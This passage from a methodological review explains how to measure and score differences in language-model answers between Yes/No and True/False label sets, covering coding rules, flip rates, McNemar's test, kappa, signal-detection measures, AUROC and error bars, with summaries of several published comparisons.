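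In recent papers, agreement between the two readings ranges from almost perfect to very poor. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that they matched in 98.8 to 99.9% of replies on four question sets, both for the base version of OLMo-2 and after its first round of instruction training. But *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), which asked for numerical ratings, found that an OLMo model wrote its most probable answer for as few as 58% of the items, while Qwen3-8B did so for 95 to 99%. Some of the mismatch is technical, because a number can take several tokens and the most probable first token need not begin the most probable number. One-word answers such as Yes and True mostly avoid that problem.

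The choice between reading probabilities and reading text can also change a model's score. In the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the researchers ranked the answers by probability and 45.7% when they scored its text, while Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. With differences this large, reading one label set from probabilities and the other from text would make the comparison worthless.

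*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token of a reply can mislead. The reply may begin with something other than an answer, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or the first token may match a permitted answer without being the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The second problem also occurs with yes/no and true/false questions. "No doubt it is" starts with "No" but accepts the proposition, and "True, many people think so, but they are mistaken" starts with "True" but rejects it.

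Their remedy is to write the opening of the model's reply for it, such as "The correct option is:", so that the next token should be the answer. This raised average accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Not every service allows this. The opening also has to suit both label sets; "My answer is:", for example, works equally well before Yes and True.

Written answers are the better main record for most purposes because they are what users see. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed, at least in models where the two disagreed. A test based only on first tokens could therefore exaggerate the effect of the label words. The log-odds and the total probability of the listed answers are still worth saving when available, since the log-odds show how large the shift was behind each flip.

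A person or program has to interpret longer replies, and can misread them. Huang and colleagues used three model-based checks to re-examine replies whose opening yes or no conflicted with the rest of the sentence. The checks upheld the original reading of the full sentence in 93 to 96% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain questions. Much of the apparent conflict after plain questions may therefore have come from errors by the model that first read the sentences.

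### Coding replies that give no clear answer

Some replies contain neither permitted word, or contain one without settling the question. The researcher should decide how to code them before seeing any results, since it is tempting afterwards to pick the rule that gives the neater finding. For the statement "Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc" with True/False as the permitted answers, the rules could be:

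| Reply | Code |
|---|---|
| True. | Accepts |
| Yes, it is. | Accepts, wrong vocabulary |
| Probably true. | Accepts, hedged |
| It depends how you measure height. | No verdict |
| I can't answer that. | Refusal |
| An empty or cut-off reply | Technical failure, run again |

Counting "Yes, it is" as an acceptance is safe here because the statement is positive. The same answer to a negated statement would be ambiguous, so "no verdict" would be the better code.

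Dropping everything outside the permitted vocabulary can both create and hide flips. Suppose a researcher runs each prompt three times and takes the majority verdict. The Yes/No prompt produces three Yes answers for each of two questions, and the True/False prompt produces these replies:

| Question | Replies to the True/False prompt | Verdict if "Yes" and "No" are dropped | Verdict if they count |
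|---|---|---|---|
| First | False, Yes, Yes | Rejects: a flip | Accepts: no flip |
| Second | True, No, No | Accepts: no flip | Rejects: a flip |

Dropping the replies gets both questions wrong, and the total of one flip comes out right only by luck.

Removing whole questions can distort the result as well. Suppose the model answers all 100 questions clearly under Yes/No but only 80 under True/False, and 4 of those 80 flip. The flip rate among the clear answers is 5%. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of the other questions could also be flips, so the rate for the whole set lies between 4% and 24%. The full rate may well be above 5%, because models are likely to hedge on questions where they are nearly undecided. Counting the 20 unclear replies as False would be no better, since every one of those questions that the model answered Yes would then count as a flip.

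The acceptance rate can change even if no answers flip. If the model accepts 60 propositions and rejects 40 under Yes/No, then hedges on 20 of the rejected ones under True/False and answers the rest as before, excluding those 20 replies raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 75%. The results should include the number of unclear replies for each label set and the lowest and highest flip rates possible given those replies.

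The refusal rate depends on the model and the topic. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) recorded 195 refusals in 82,935 calls to GPT-5 (0.24%), while the smallest Llama 2 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues refused every question in one set about moral scenarios. Models without instruction training give many more invalid replies, as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found, because they haven't been trained to keep to the requested format.

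Automatically coded answers need checking by hand. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which dealt with longer replies, searched for phrases such as "I can't" and also counted any reply under 50 characters as a refusal. The original search missed refusals written with curly rather than straight apostrophes. In a yes/no test, the length rule would discard every one-word answer, and the phrase search would discard "Yes, though I can't be certain".

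Simple word matching can also be inaccurate. When Wang and colleagues used it to sort survey replies into the available options, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a model they had trained on about a thousand hand-coded replies. One-word answers are much easier to sort, but checking some replies from each label set by hand would show whether the program is equally accurate on each set.

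In the study of cultural norms, a software fault meant that ratings were stored for only 15.6% of an early set of 67,340 GPT-5 calls. The researchers discovered the fault after they had already built hypotheses on the faulty figures. They could correct the data without repeating the calls because they had saved every reply in full. Anyone running a yes/no test should also save every full reply, along with the exact prompt, model version, settings and time.

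## Scoring agreement, bias and accuracy

Once every reply has a code, the researcher can compare the verdicts. Suppose a test has 400 propositions, half of them true. Under Yes/No, the model accepts 150 of the true propositions and 10 of the false ones. Under True/False, it accepts the same 160, plus 30 more true propositions and 30 more false ones.

Between the two pairs of answer words, 60 of the model's verdicts changed, all from rejecting to accepting. Its accuracy is 85% with both pairs, because the 30 true propositions it now gets right offset the 30 false ones it now gets wrong. Comparing only the accuracies would therefore not show that the answer words made a difference.

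For comparison, a second fictional model gives the same Yes/No answers and also flips on 60 propositions, but 30 of the flips go towards acceptance and 30 towards rejection.

| Model | Propositions | Accepts under both | Accepts only under Yes/No | Accepts only under True/False | Rejects under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way flips | 200 true | 150 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| One-way flips | 200 false | 10 | 0 | 30 | 160 |
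| Balanced flips | 200 true | 125 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Balanced flips | 200 false | 5 | 5 | 5 | 185 |

### Flips and the repeat-run baseline

The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of propositions:

$$F = \frac{\text{flips}}{n}$$

The flip rate is 60/400, or 15%, for both models, so it can't distinguish a one-way shift from changes in both directions. It also doesn't show whether the flips corrected errors or introduced them. Huang and Zhang (2026) make the same objection in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* about flips that occur after a user disputes a model's answer. A single flip rate counts all such changes alike, even though one of their eleven models reworked the problem and corrected itself while another abandoned right answers.

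Some of the 60 flips might also have happened without any change of answer words. The remedy is to subtract the repeat-run baseline, averaged over the two label sets:

$$E = F - \frac{B_{\text{Yes/No}} + B_{\text{True/False}}}{2}$$

Each $B$ is the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt. If the first fictional model had baselines of 4% and 6%, its excess flip rate $E$ would be 10 points.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, used this subtraction to test a question-answering system before and after giving it more web pages to search. On 400 questions, the answers differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons between the two versions. But they also differed in 10.9% of comparisons between runs of the same version, which leaves an excess of 10.25 points. Counting differences in wording as well raised the two figures to 81.2% and 74.8%, so nearly all of that disagreement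 was noise.

The excess is not the percentage of questions that the change affected. If a model accepts a proposition with probability $p$ under Yes/No and $q$ under True/False, Ning and Li's formula reduces to

$$E = (p - q)^2$$

Squaring reduces small shifts to almost nothing. A model that accepted every proposition 45% of the time under Yes/No and 55% of the time under True/False would have an excess flip rate of only 1 point, although its acceptance rate rose by 10 points. A low excess flip rate therefore doesn't rule out a widespread bias, so the change in acceptance rate needs reporting too.

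A baseline estimated from only two runs can be misleading. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,380 questions three times at temperature 0, restarting it between runs and changing nothing else. Between 25 and 62 answers flipped between right and wrong, depending on which two runs Rane compared. When the pair with the fewest flips served as the baseline, the third run failed a test for excess flips even though its set-up was identical. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs. Sending the questions in a different order raised the average baseline flip rate from 1.38% to 1.72%, so a researcher who shuffles the prompts in the main comparison should also shuffle them in the baseline runs.

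### The direction of the flips

Let $n_+$ be the number of flips towards acceptance when the label set changes from Yes/No to True/False, and $n_-$ the number towards rejection. The change in the acceptance rate is

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

This is +15 points for the first model and zero for the second. *McNemar's test* checks whether such an imbalance could easily be chance. It uses only the questions that flipped because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the others carry no information about a difference. With a small correction for whole numbers, the statistic is

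$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_+ - n_-| - 1)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. The first model's value is 59²/60, about 58, and the second's is 0.02.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes an exact version that works better when flips are few. This version treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For a split of 60 to 0, that probability is about two in a billion billion.

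The exact test can reach the 5% level only with at least six flips, all in one direction. When Sun and colleagues reversed the printed order, only three stable answers changed, so the test would have given p = 0.25 even if all three had gone the same way.

The same test gives a very different result here when it compares correctness. Of the first model's 60 flips, 30 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 30 did the reverse, so the test finds no difference in accuracy (p = 1). In a real case, Rane found that storing some of the Qwen3 model's intermediate results at lower precision made 63 answers right and 61 wrong (p = 0.93), leaving accuracy almost unchanged. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) likewise used McNemar's test to check whether one prompt was right more often than another. Reporting only that "McNemar's test was not significant" is therefore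 ambiguous, because the verdicts may have shifted heavily while the errors cancelled out.

### Cohen's kappa

Two sets of verdicts will agree on some questions by luck. A model that accepts nearly everything under both label sets will show high agreement even if the few rejections fall on different questions. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. The formula, as *SyntaxBench* (2026) gives it, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

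where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

The first model gives the same verdict under both label pairs on 85% of the questions. It accepts 40% under Yes/No and 55% under True/False, so unrelated verdicts at those rates would agree on 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 49% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71. The second model accepts 40% both times, which raises the expected agreement to 52% and lowers kappa to 0.69. Both models have the same number of flips, but the one with the strong one-way bias gets the slightly better score.

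Kappa can also be low when flips are rare. Suppose a model rejects 20 of the 400 propositions under each label set, including 10 that it rejects under both. The flip rate is only 5%, a third of the rate in the main example, but kappa is 0.47. If the model accepts everything both times, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kappa is useful for comparing models with similar acceptance rates, but it should always be reported with the flip rate and the acceptance rates.

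### Accuracy and the share right under both

Accuracy has to be reported separately for each label set, since an average would hide the difference when a model does well with one pair of words and badly with the other. The share of questions answered correctly under both label sets shows how often the model gets the same questions right, which the two accuracies alone don't show. That share is 310 out of 400, or 77.5%, for both fictional models.

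When every reply is a clear verdict, this share follows from the other scores. A flip on a yes/no question always means that exactly one of the two answers is right, so

$$\text{right under both} = \frac{A_{\text{Yes/No}} + A_{\text{True/False}} - F}{2}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Here that is (0.85 + 0.85 − 0.15)/2. It adds no information when there are only two label sets, but it is easy to understand, and with more prompts per question it no longer follows from the accuracies and pairwise flip rates.

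Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, proposed scoring models this way on multiple-choice exams, under the name *consistent accuracy*. They wrote three variants of each question, by shuffling the options, replacing the letters A to D with emoji, and turning the question into a True/False judgment. If $C_0^{(i)}$ is 1 when the model answers the original question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $C_v^{(i)}$ is the same for variant $v$, the score is

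$$CA_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_0^{(i)} \prod_{v \in V} C_v^{(i)}$$

A single wrong answer makes the product zero, so a question counts only if the model gets every version right. On MMLU, a large English exam collection, Platypus2-13B scored 57.1% on the original questions. Its score fell to 37.6% when it also had to answer the shuffled and emoji versions correctly, and to 29.4% with the True/False version added. Llama 2 70B's score fell less, from 69.1% to 54.2% and then 50.1%. The rankings also changed, especially among the smaller models. These models are old, but the method applies to any set of matched prompts.

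Consistent accuracy is bound to fall as the number of prompt variants grows, so scores based on different numbers of variants are not comparable. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of eight variants, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 43% of the time. Some of the fall also comes from ordinary randomness between runs, which Zhou and colleagues did not subtract.

Later work has mostly tried to relax the all-or-nothing rule. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) calculate the share of variants that the model gets right for each question, then count the questions whose share reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 1, this *minimum-consistency accuracy* is the strict score, which is 77.5% in the 400-question example. At a threshold of 0.5 it rises to 92.5%, because the 60 flipped questions also count. Cavalin and colleagues plot the score against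 the threshold and condense the curve into a single index by multiplying the area under it by a measure of how closely it resembles a perfect model's flat line. With eight prompts per proposition, the curve can show whether a model fails on one unusual prompt or on half of them, but it adds little with only two label sets.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports accuracy on the original question, average accuracy over its paraphrases, and the accuracy of a majority vote over all the versions. A majority vote needs at least three versions, since two can tie. Majority-vote accuracy doesn't show how often answers flip between versions, because a question answered correctly in five of eight versions counts the same as one answered correctly in all eight.

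Other scores need no answer key, so they suit moral or political questions. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describes a *consistency rate* that measures how often answers to the same question agree across prompts and random seeds. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of prompts that produce the most common answer. With two possible answers, this share cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.6 indicates very poor agreement. A model that always says yes would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

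### Why true propositions alone are not enough

Zhou and colleagues built each True/False question from the correct option of the original, so a model that accepted every option would have scored 100%. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection, the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 scored 54.3% on the original questions and 88.5% on the True/False version. On MMLU, Vicuna-13B fell from 55.7% to 28.3%. Changes this large are unlikely to reflect differences in what the models knew. A bias towards accepting options in Baichuan2 and rejecting them in Vicuna would explain both results, although some of Vicuna's errors may have been replies that contained neither answer word.

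The fictional model with one-way flips shows how a test that uses only true or only false propositions can mislead. On the true propositions, its accuracy is 90% under True/False and 75% under Yes/No, so the Yes/No wording seems to make it less accurate. On the false propositions, its accuracy is 80% under True/False and 95% under Yes/No, which suggests the opposite. Both results arise because the model accepts propositions more often under True/False.

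A real loss of ability could have produced the same result on the true propositions. Suppose the model still accepted 75% of them under Yes/No but accepted 35% of the false ones instead of 5%. Its overall accuracy would be 70% rather than 85%. Because the model accepts the same share of true propositions in both cases, results on those propositions alone can't distinguish a bias towards answering "No" from a loss of ability.

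### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, has separate measures for these two kinds of change. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, measures how well the model separates true propositions from false ones. The *criterion*, written $c$, measures how much evidence it requires before accepting. Both depend on the hit rate $H$, the share of true propositions that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate $FA$, the share of false propositions that it accepts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

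$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right)$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and −1.64 for 5%. A $d'$ of 0 means the model accepts true and false propositions equally often. The model leans towards rejecting propositions when $c$ is positive and towards accepting them when $c$ is negative.

Under Yes/No, the first model has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so $d'$ is 0.674 + 1.645, or 2.32, and $c$ is +0.49. Under True/False, the rates are 0.90 and 0.20, so $d'$ is 2.12 and $c$ is −0.22. In the confused version, with a false-alarm rate of 0.35, $d'$ would have been only 1.06.

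| Score | One-way flips | Balanced flips |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy, Yes/No and True/False | 85% and 85% | 85% and 85% |
| Right under both | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Change in acceptance | +15 points | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| $d'$, Yes/No and True/False | 2.32 and 2.12 | 2.32 and 2.32 |
| $c$, Yes/No and True/False | +0.49 and −0.22 | +0.49 and +0.49 |

For the model with balanced flips, $d'$ and $c$ are identical under both label sets, so someone who reported only these two numbers would miss all 60 flips. Both are calculated from the model's error rates on true and false propositions, so they don't depend on which propositions in each group it gets wrong.

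Real models with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite criteria. Dong and colleagues examined a test of whether models call an external tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on cases that need the tool and the accuracy on cases that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

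The printed order of the answers also mainly affects the criterion. Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) tested whether models can tell human from AI writing and found that swapping the order moved $c$ by 0.78 on average and $d'$ by 0.16. One model labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. A shift in $c$ between label sets can come from the words, their order or a general bias against accepting, and $c$ alone doesn't show which.

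The small fall in $d'$ in the fictional example, from 2.32 to 2.12, is weak evidence of lost ability. A rough 95% interval for the change, accounting for the pairing, is −0.53 to +0.14, which includes zero. The interval for the change in $c$ is −0.87 to −0.54, so that shift is clearly real.

The formula for $d'$ also assumes that the evidence varies equally among true and false propositions. If it varies more among the true ones, moving the criterion changes $d'$ even when the model's ability stays the same. In this example, both pairs of rates would fit a single pair of bell curves if the spread for the false propositions were 0.76 times that for the true ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions.

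The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of accepted propositions in each group and 1 to the group's total. With this correction, the small Qwen3 model that answered YES to all of Villuri and colleagues' 1,200 logic questions would get a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of about −3.1.

### Why AUROC can stay the same

The same Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.89 for the difference between its YES and NO scores. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the propositions, so it makes no difference where the cut-off between accepting and rejecting lies. If a new label set raises every log-odds by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does AUROC, but every proposition that crosses zero flips. Four invented propositions are enough to show this:

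| Proposition | Log-odds, Yes/No | Verdict | Log-odds, True/False | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | accepts | 2.7 | accepts |
| True | −0.2 | rejects | 0.5 | accepts |
| False | −0.6 | rejects | 0.1 | accepts |
| False | −3.0 | rejects | −2.3 | rejects |

Both true propositions rank above both false ones each time, so AUROC is a perfect 1 each time, and accuracy stays at 75%. But half of the verdicts flipped because all the log-odds rose by 0.7.

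Laubrock converts AUROC into a sensitivity with

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUROC})$$

which gives about 1.7 for the Qwen3 model, compared with 0 from its verdicts. The higher number describes how well its scores separate valid from invalid conclusions, and the lower one what a user would get. A test of label words needs both when log-odds are available.

The AUROC can stay the same even if the model assesses individual propositions differently, because the model could rank some true propositions higher and others lower under the new label set, with no net effect. Correlating the log-odds across the two label sets would reveal these changes. A high correlation and a shift in the average suggest a bias that affects all propositions alike, whereas a low correlation means the label set changes how the model ranks individual propositions.

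### Uncertainty and the number of questions

A score from 400 questions would have come out somewhat differently with another 400 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual questions. If $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ under True/False minus its score under Yes/No, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, the standard error and the 95% interval are

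$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}}, \qquad \bar{d} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

In the one-way example, the difference in accuracy is 0, with an interval of ±3.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would widen the interval to ±4.9 points. Scoring each answer 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, instead of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, gives an interval of 11.5 to 18.5 points for the change in acceptance.

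These formulas treat the questions as independent, but different versions of one question aren't. The eight prompts from the two-by-two design with both printed orders allow four comparisons between Yes/No and True/False for each proposition, or 800 comparisons for 200 propositions. If the four always came out the same, there would really be only 200 pieces of evidence, and an interval based on 800 would be half as wide as it should be. Miller's correction adds up the deviations within each group $g$ before squaring them:

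$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The correction can be large. On a maths test with the same questions in several languages, Miller found that grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

A *bootstrap* does the same job for scores without a simple formula, such as kappa or the excess flip rate. The researcher draws 200 propositions at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each one together. The researcher calculates the score for several thousand such draws and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way. Propositions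 about the same subject, such as Armstrong's six questions about chess, should be drawn together as a group. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. To detect a difference of $\delta$ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

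where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. With Miller's illustrative value of 1/9, a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. When each label set gives one verdict per question, $V$ is almost equal to the flip rate, which makes the formula easy to apply:

| Flip rate | Questions needed to detect a 3-point difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 15% | about 1,300 |
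| 30% | about 2,600 |

The flip rate here includes random flips, so testing an unstable model takes more questions. With 400 questions and a flip rate of 15%, a test can reliably detect a difference of about 5.4 points but will often miss smaller ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for classifying scanned documents and, with 1,001 documents, could measure differences to within 1.2 to 2.4 points. It also used Cochran's Q, which tests whether any of three or more prompts differ and would suit a comparison that adds Correct/Incorrect as a third label set.

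Repeating each prompt helps detect smaller differences when a model's answers vary randomly between runs. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Beyond a certain number of runs, only adding more questions helps.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change the quantity being measured. At temperature 0, a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.51 answers Yes every time, and at 0.49 it never does. Temperature 0 is right for studying a system that runs at that setting. Otherwise, token probabilities or several runs at the normal temperature better measure how far the answers moved.

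## Measured differences between Yes/No and True/False

Few researchers have tested a model on the same questions with both Yes/No and True/False labels and published both scores. The differences they found range from almost nothing to 27 percentage points of accuracy. The studies used different models, questions and metrics, so these differences aren't directly comparable.

### A 27-point drop in GPT-3.5

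Song and colleagues found the largest difference. They picked 300 school maths problems at random from the GSM8K collection, added a proposed answer to each, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the answer was right. For a problem about sharing three dozen eggs among four children, the prompt phrased as a question would end "Is the answer 9? True or False", and the one phrased as a statement would end "The answer of the question is 9. True or False". The Yes/No prompts differed only in the answer words. They ran each prompt once, at temperature 0.

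| Prompt | Accuracy with "True or False" | Accuracy with "Yes or No" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 75.67% | 49.00% | −26.67 |
| Statement | 77.00% | 62.00% | −15.00 |
| Question, solve first | 80.33% | 80.00% | −0.33 |
| Statement, solve first | 82.33% | 87.67% | +5.34 |

All the changes were statistically significant except the one for questions with the instruction to solve first.

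The two prompts without that instruction, each tested with both label sets, form a full two-by-two design. Yes/No did worse with questions (49%) than with statements (62%). If the drop came from a poor fit between sentence and answer words, Yes/No should have done better with questions, because people normally answer questions with yes or no.

These accuracies seem to cover only problems where the proposed answer was right. Song and colleagues also report GPT-3.5's True/False results separately for right and wrong proposed answers. The scores for right answers are identical to the four True/False figures in the table, while those for wrong answers are between 95% and 97%. The affirmative word was therefore always correct in this comparison, so an accuracy of 49% means that GPT-3.5 accepted 49% of the right answers. There are no Yes/No scores for wrong answers.

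A bias towards No could produce the whole drop, even if GPT-3.5 was just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. With True/False and the question prompt, it accepted 75.67% of the right answers and 3.33% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity ($d'$) of 2.53. If its sensitivity was the same under Yes/No, where it accepted only 49% of the right answers, it would have accepted about 0.5% of the wrong ones. If it still accepted 3.33% of the wrong answers, its sensitivity would have fallen to 1.81. We would need the missing scores to tell which of these happened.

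Either way, switching from True/False to Yes/No made GPT-3.5 less accurate overall. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy with True/False was 86.2%. With Yes/No, it would have reached only 74.5% even if it had rejected every wrong answer. It already rejected nearly all the wrong answers under True/False, so rejecting the rest would have added little. The wrong answers were fairly easy to spot, since they were random numbers with as many digits as the right one.

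Other studies make a pull towards No plausible. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards No on yes/no questions in every model it tested, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually gave more balanced answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models gave more negative answers when a choice between neutral options was reworded as a yes/no question. The direction may vary between models, though, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some leaned strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No. None of these results shows whether the pull is weaker with True/False, as the GPT-3.5 explanation requires.

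The order of the label words could also have contributed, since Song and colleagues always put the affirmative word first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures the effect of position separately from the effect of the word.

For questions, solving the problem first nearly eliminated the difference, raising accuracy by 31 points with Yes/No but only 5 with True/False. So the answer words mattered most when the model could answer before doing the arithmetic. Once GPT-3.5 has worked out that each child gets 9 eggs, it can easily check whether the proposed answer is 9, and a moderate pull towards No is less likely to change the result. However, the 5-point gain for statements doesn't fit a constant pull towards No, because Yes/No then produced more acceptances than True/False.

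GPT-3.5 was already outdated when Song and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024. With True/False and the question prompt, the newer GPT-4o accepted 93.00% of the right answers and rejected 97.33% of the wrong ones, but they did not include it in the Yes/No comparison.

### Nearly equal AUROCs in open models

Jang and colleagues found almost no difference between Yes/No and True/False labels. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and two versions of Qwen2.5. Each model answered questions from four collections, covering school maths, general exams, science and trivia. It then assessed its own answer in response to prompts such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The prompts for the other label sets differed only in their explanation of the answer words.

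That makes sixteen combinations of model and collection. Jang and colleagues left two out of their main results because the models made fewer than 100 mistakes in each. The following scores are averages over the other fourteen combinations and five wordings of the instruction.

| Label set | AUROC of the model's verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1/0 | 0.794 |
| Yes/No | 0.788 |
| True/False | 0.779 |
| Correct/Incorrect | 0.779 |
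| A/B, with A meaning correct | 0.744 |
| A/B, with B meaning correct | 0.726 |

Jang and colleagues calculated these AUROCs from the gap between the affirmative and negative logits. Yes/No and True/False differed by only 0.009. The difference was even smaller in Gemma-2-9B, which Jang and colleagues tested after they settled on their method (0.801 and 0.800). It was also very small when the four original models judged whether one sentence follows from another (0.864 and 0.865) or whether a chatbot's reply is safe (0.894 and 0.891). These consistent results are good evidence that the models separate positive from negative cases about equally well with either pair of words.

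Using False to mean correct and True to mean incorrect lowered the AUROC much more, from 0.779 to 0.593. Reversing 1 and 0 lowered it only from 0.794 to 0.769, perhaps because digits are less strongly associated with "correct" and "incorrect" than True and False are.

The AUROCs don't give a flip rate, because shifting every log-odds by the same amount can reverse verdicts without changing AUROC. An average over fourteen combinations can also hide changes in opposite directions.

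The closest thing to a flip rate in the study concerns negation. For one check, Jang and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model expressed the same judgment after a plain question and its negated version. They discarded 26% to 56% of the cases, depending on the model, nearly always because the two judgments disagreed. They did not publish a comparable figure for Yes/No and True/False.

### Questions that contradict common sense

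In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared answer words on 80 questions whose right answers go against common sense. The questions come from CLadder, a collection about cause and effect. Each describes an imaginary situation, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model has to answer from that description rather than from what it knows about the world.

Ding and Zhang mainly studied the difference between a model's internal state and its answer. Across open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the right answer from the internal state at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' Yes/No answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time. To test whether the words Yes and No caused the errors, Ding and Zhang gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the same questions with other answer words.

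| Answer format | Accuracy | 95% interval | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 18.75% | 10.0 to 26.3% | 0.193 |
| True/False | 32.5% | 22.5 to 42.5% | 0.331 |
| Yes/No in Chinese | 28.75% | 18.8 to 38.8% | 0.376 |
| A for "Yes, …", B for "No, …" | 37.5% | 27.5 to 47.5% | 0.380 |

The accuracies for Yes/No and the letters follow from the gaps Ding and Zhang report between each format and the probe. They describe True/False as the most accurate format, but the gaps they report imply that the letters were more accurate.

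True/False produced 26 right answers out of 80 and Yes/No produced 15, a difference of 13.75 percentage points. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference would still be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test if no more than 25 answers changed between the two formats. Ding and Zhang don't report how many changed.

The affirmative answer was always correct, as in the GPT-3.5 comparison, so True/False may have scored higher only because the model was more willing to accept a proposition with those labels. None of the formats came close to the probe's accuracy, which supports Ding and Zhang's claim that the gap isn't specific to the English words Yes and No.

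Other parts of the prompt mattered more. In the main experiment, the same model answered Yes to 67.5% of 80 such questions, although Yes was correct for 47.5%, and it was right half the time. In the comparison of answer words, it answered Yes to only 18.75%, although Yes was always correct. The questions were worded differently in the two experiments, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the drop in Yes answers is more than three times the difference between Yes/No and True/False.

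The model did far better, with accuracy of about 99 to 100%, when it had to choose between two statements about the direction of cause and effect. The content of the options evidently mattered, because a general preference for option A can't explain the improvement. A was always the correct option in at least one of these tests, but it was also correct in the last row of the table, where accuracy was only 37.5%.

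### A null result without figures

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found no significant difference between Yes/No and True/False in how often altering a model's internal activations made it give the opposite answer. They tested five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models on simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." They did not compare the models' ordinary answers.

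Their main experiments used Yes and No. They report that using lower-case yes/no or true/false had no significant effect on the results, but give no numbers. This is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The models nearly always answered correctly before the alteration, so their log-odds were probably far from zero, and a small shift caused by the answer words would rarely have changed an answer. The alterations also switched 91 to 100% of the answers in the three larger models, which left little room for another label set to increase the effect.

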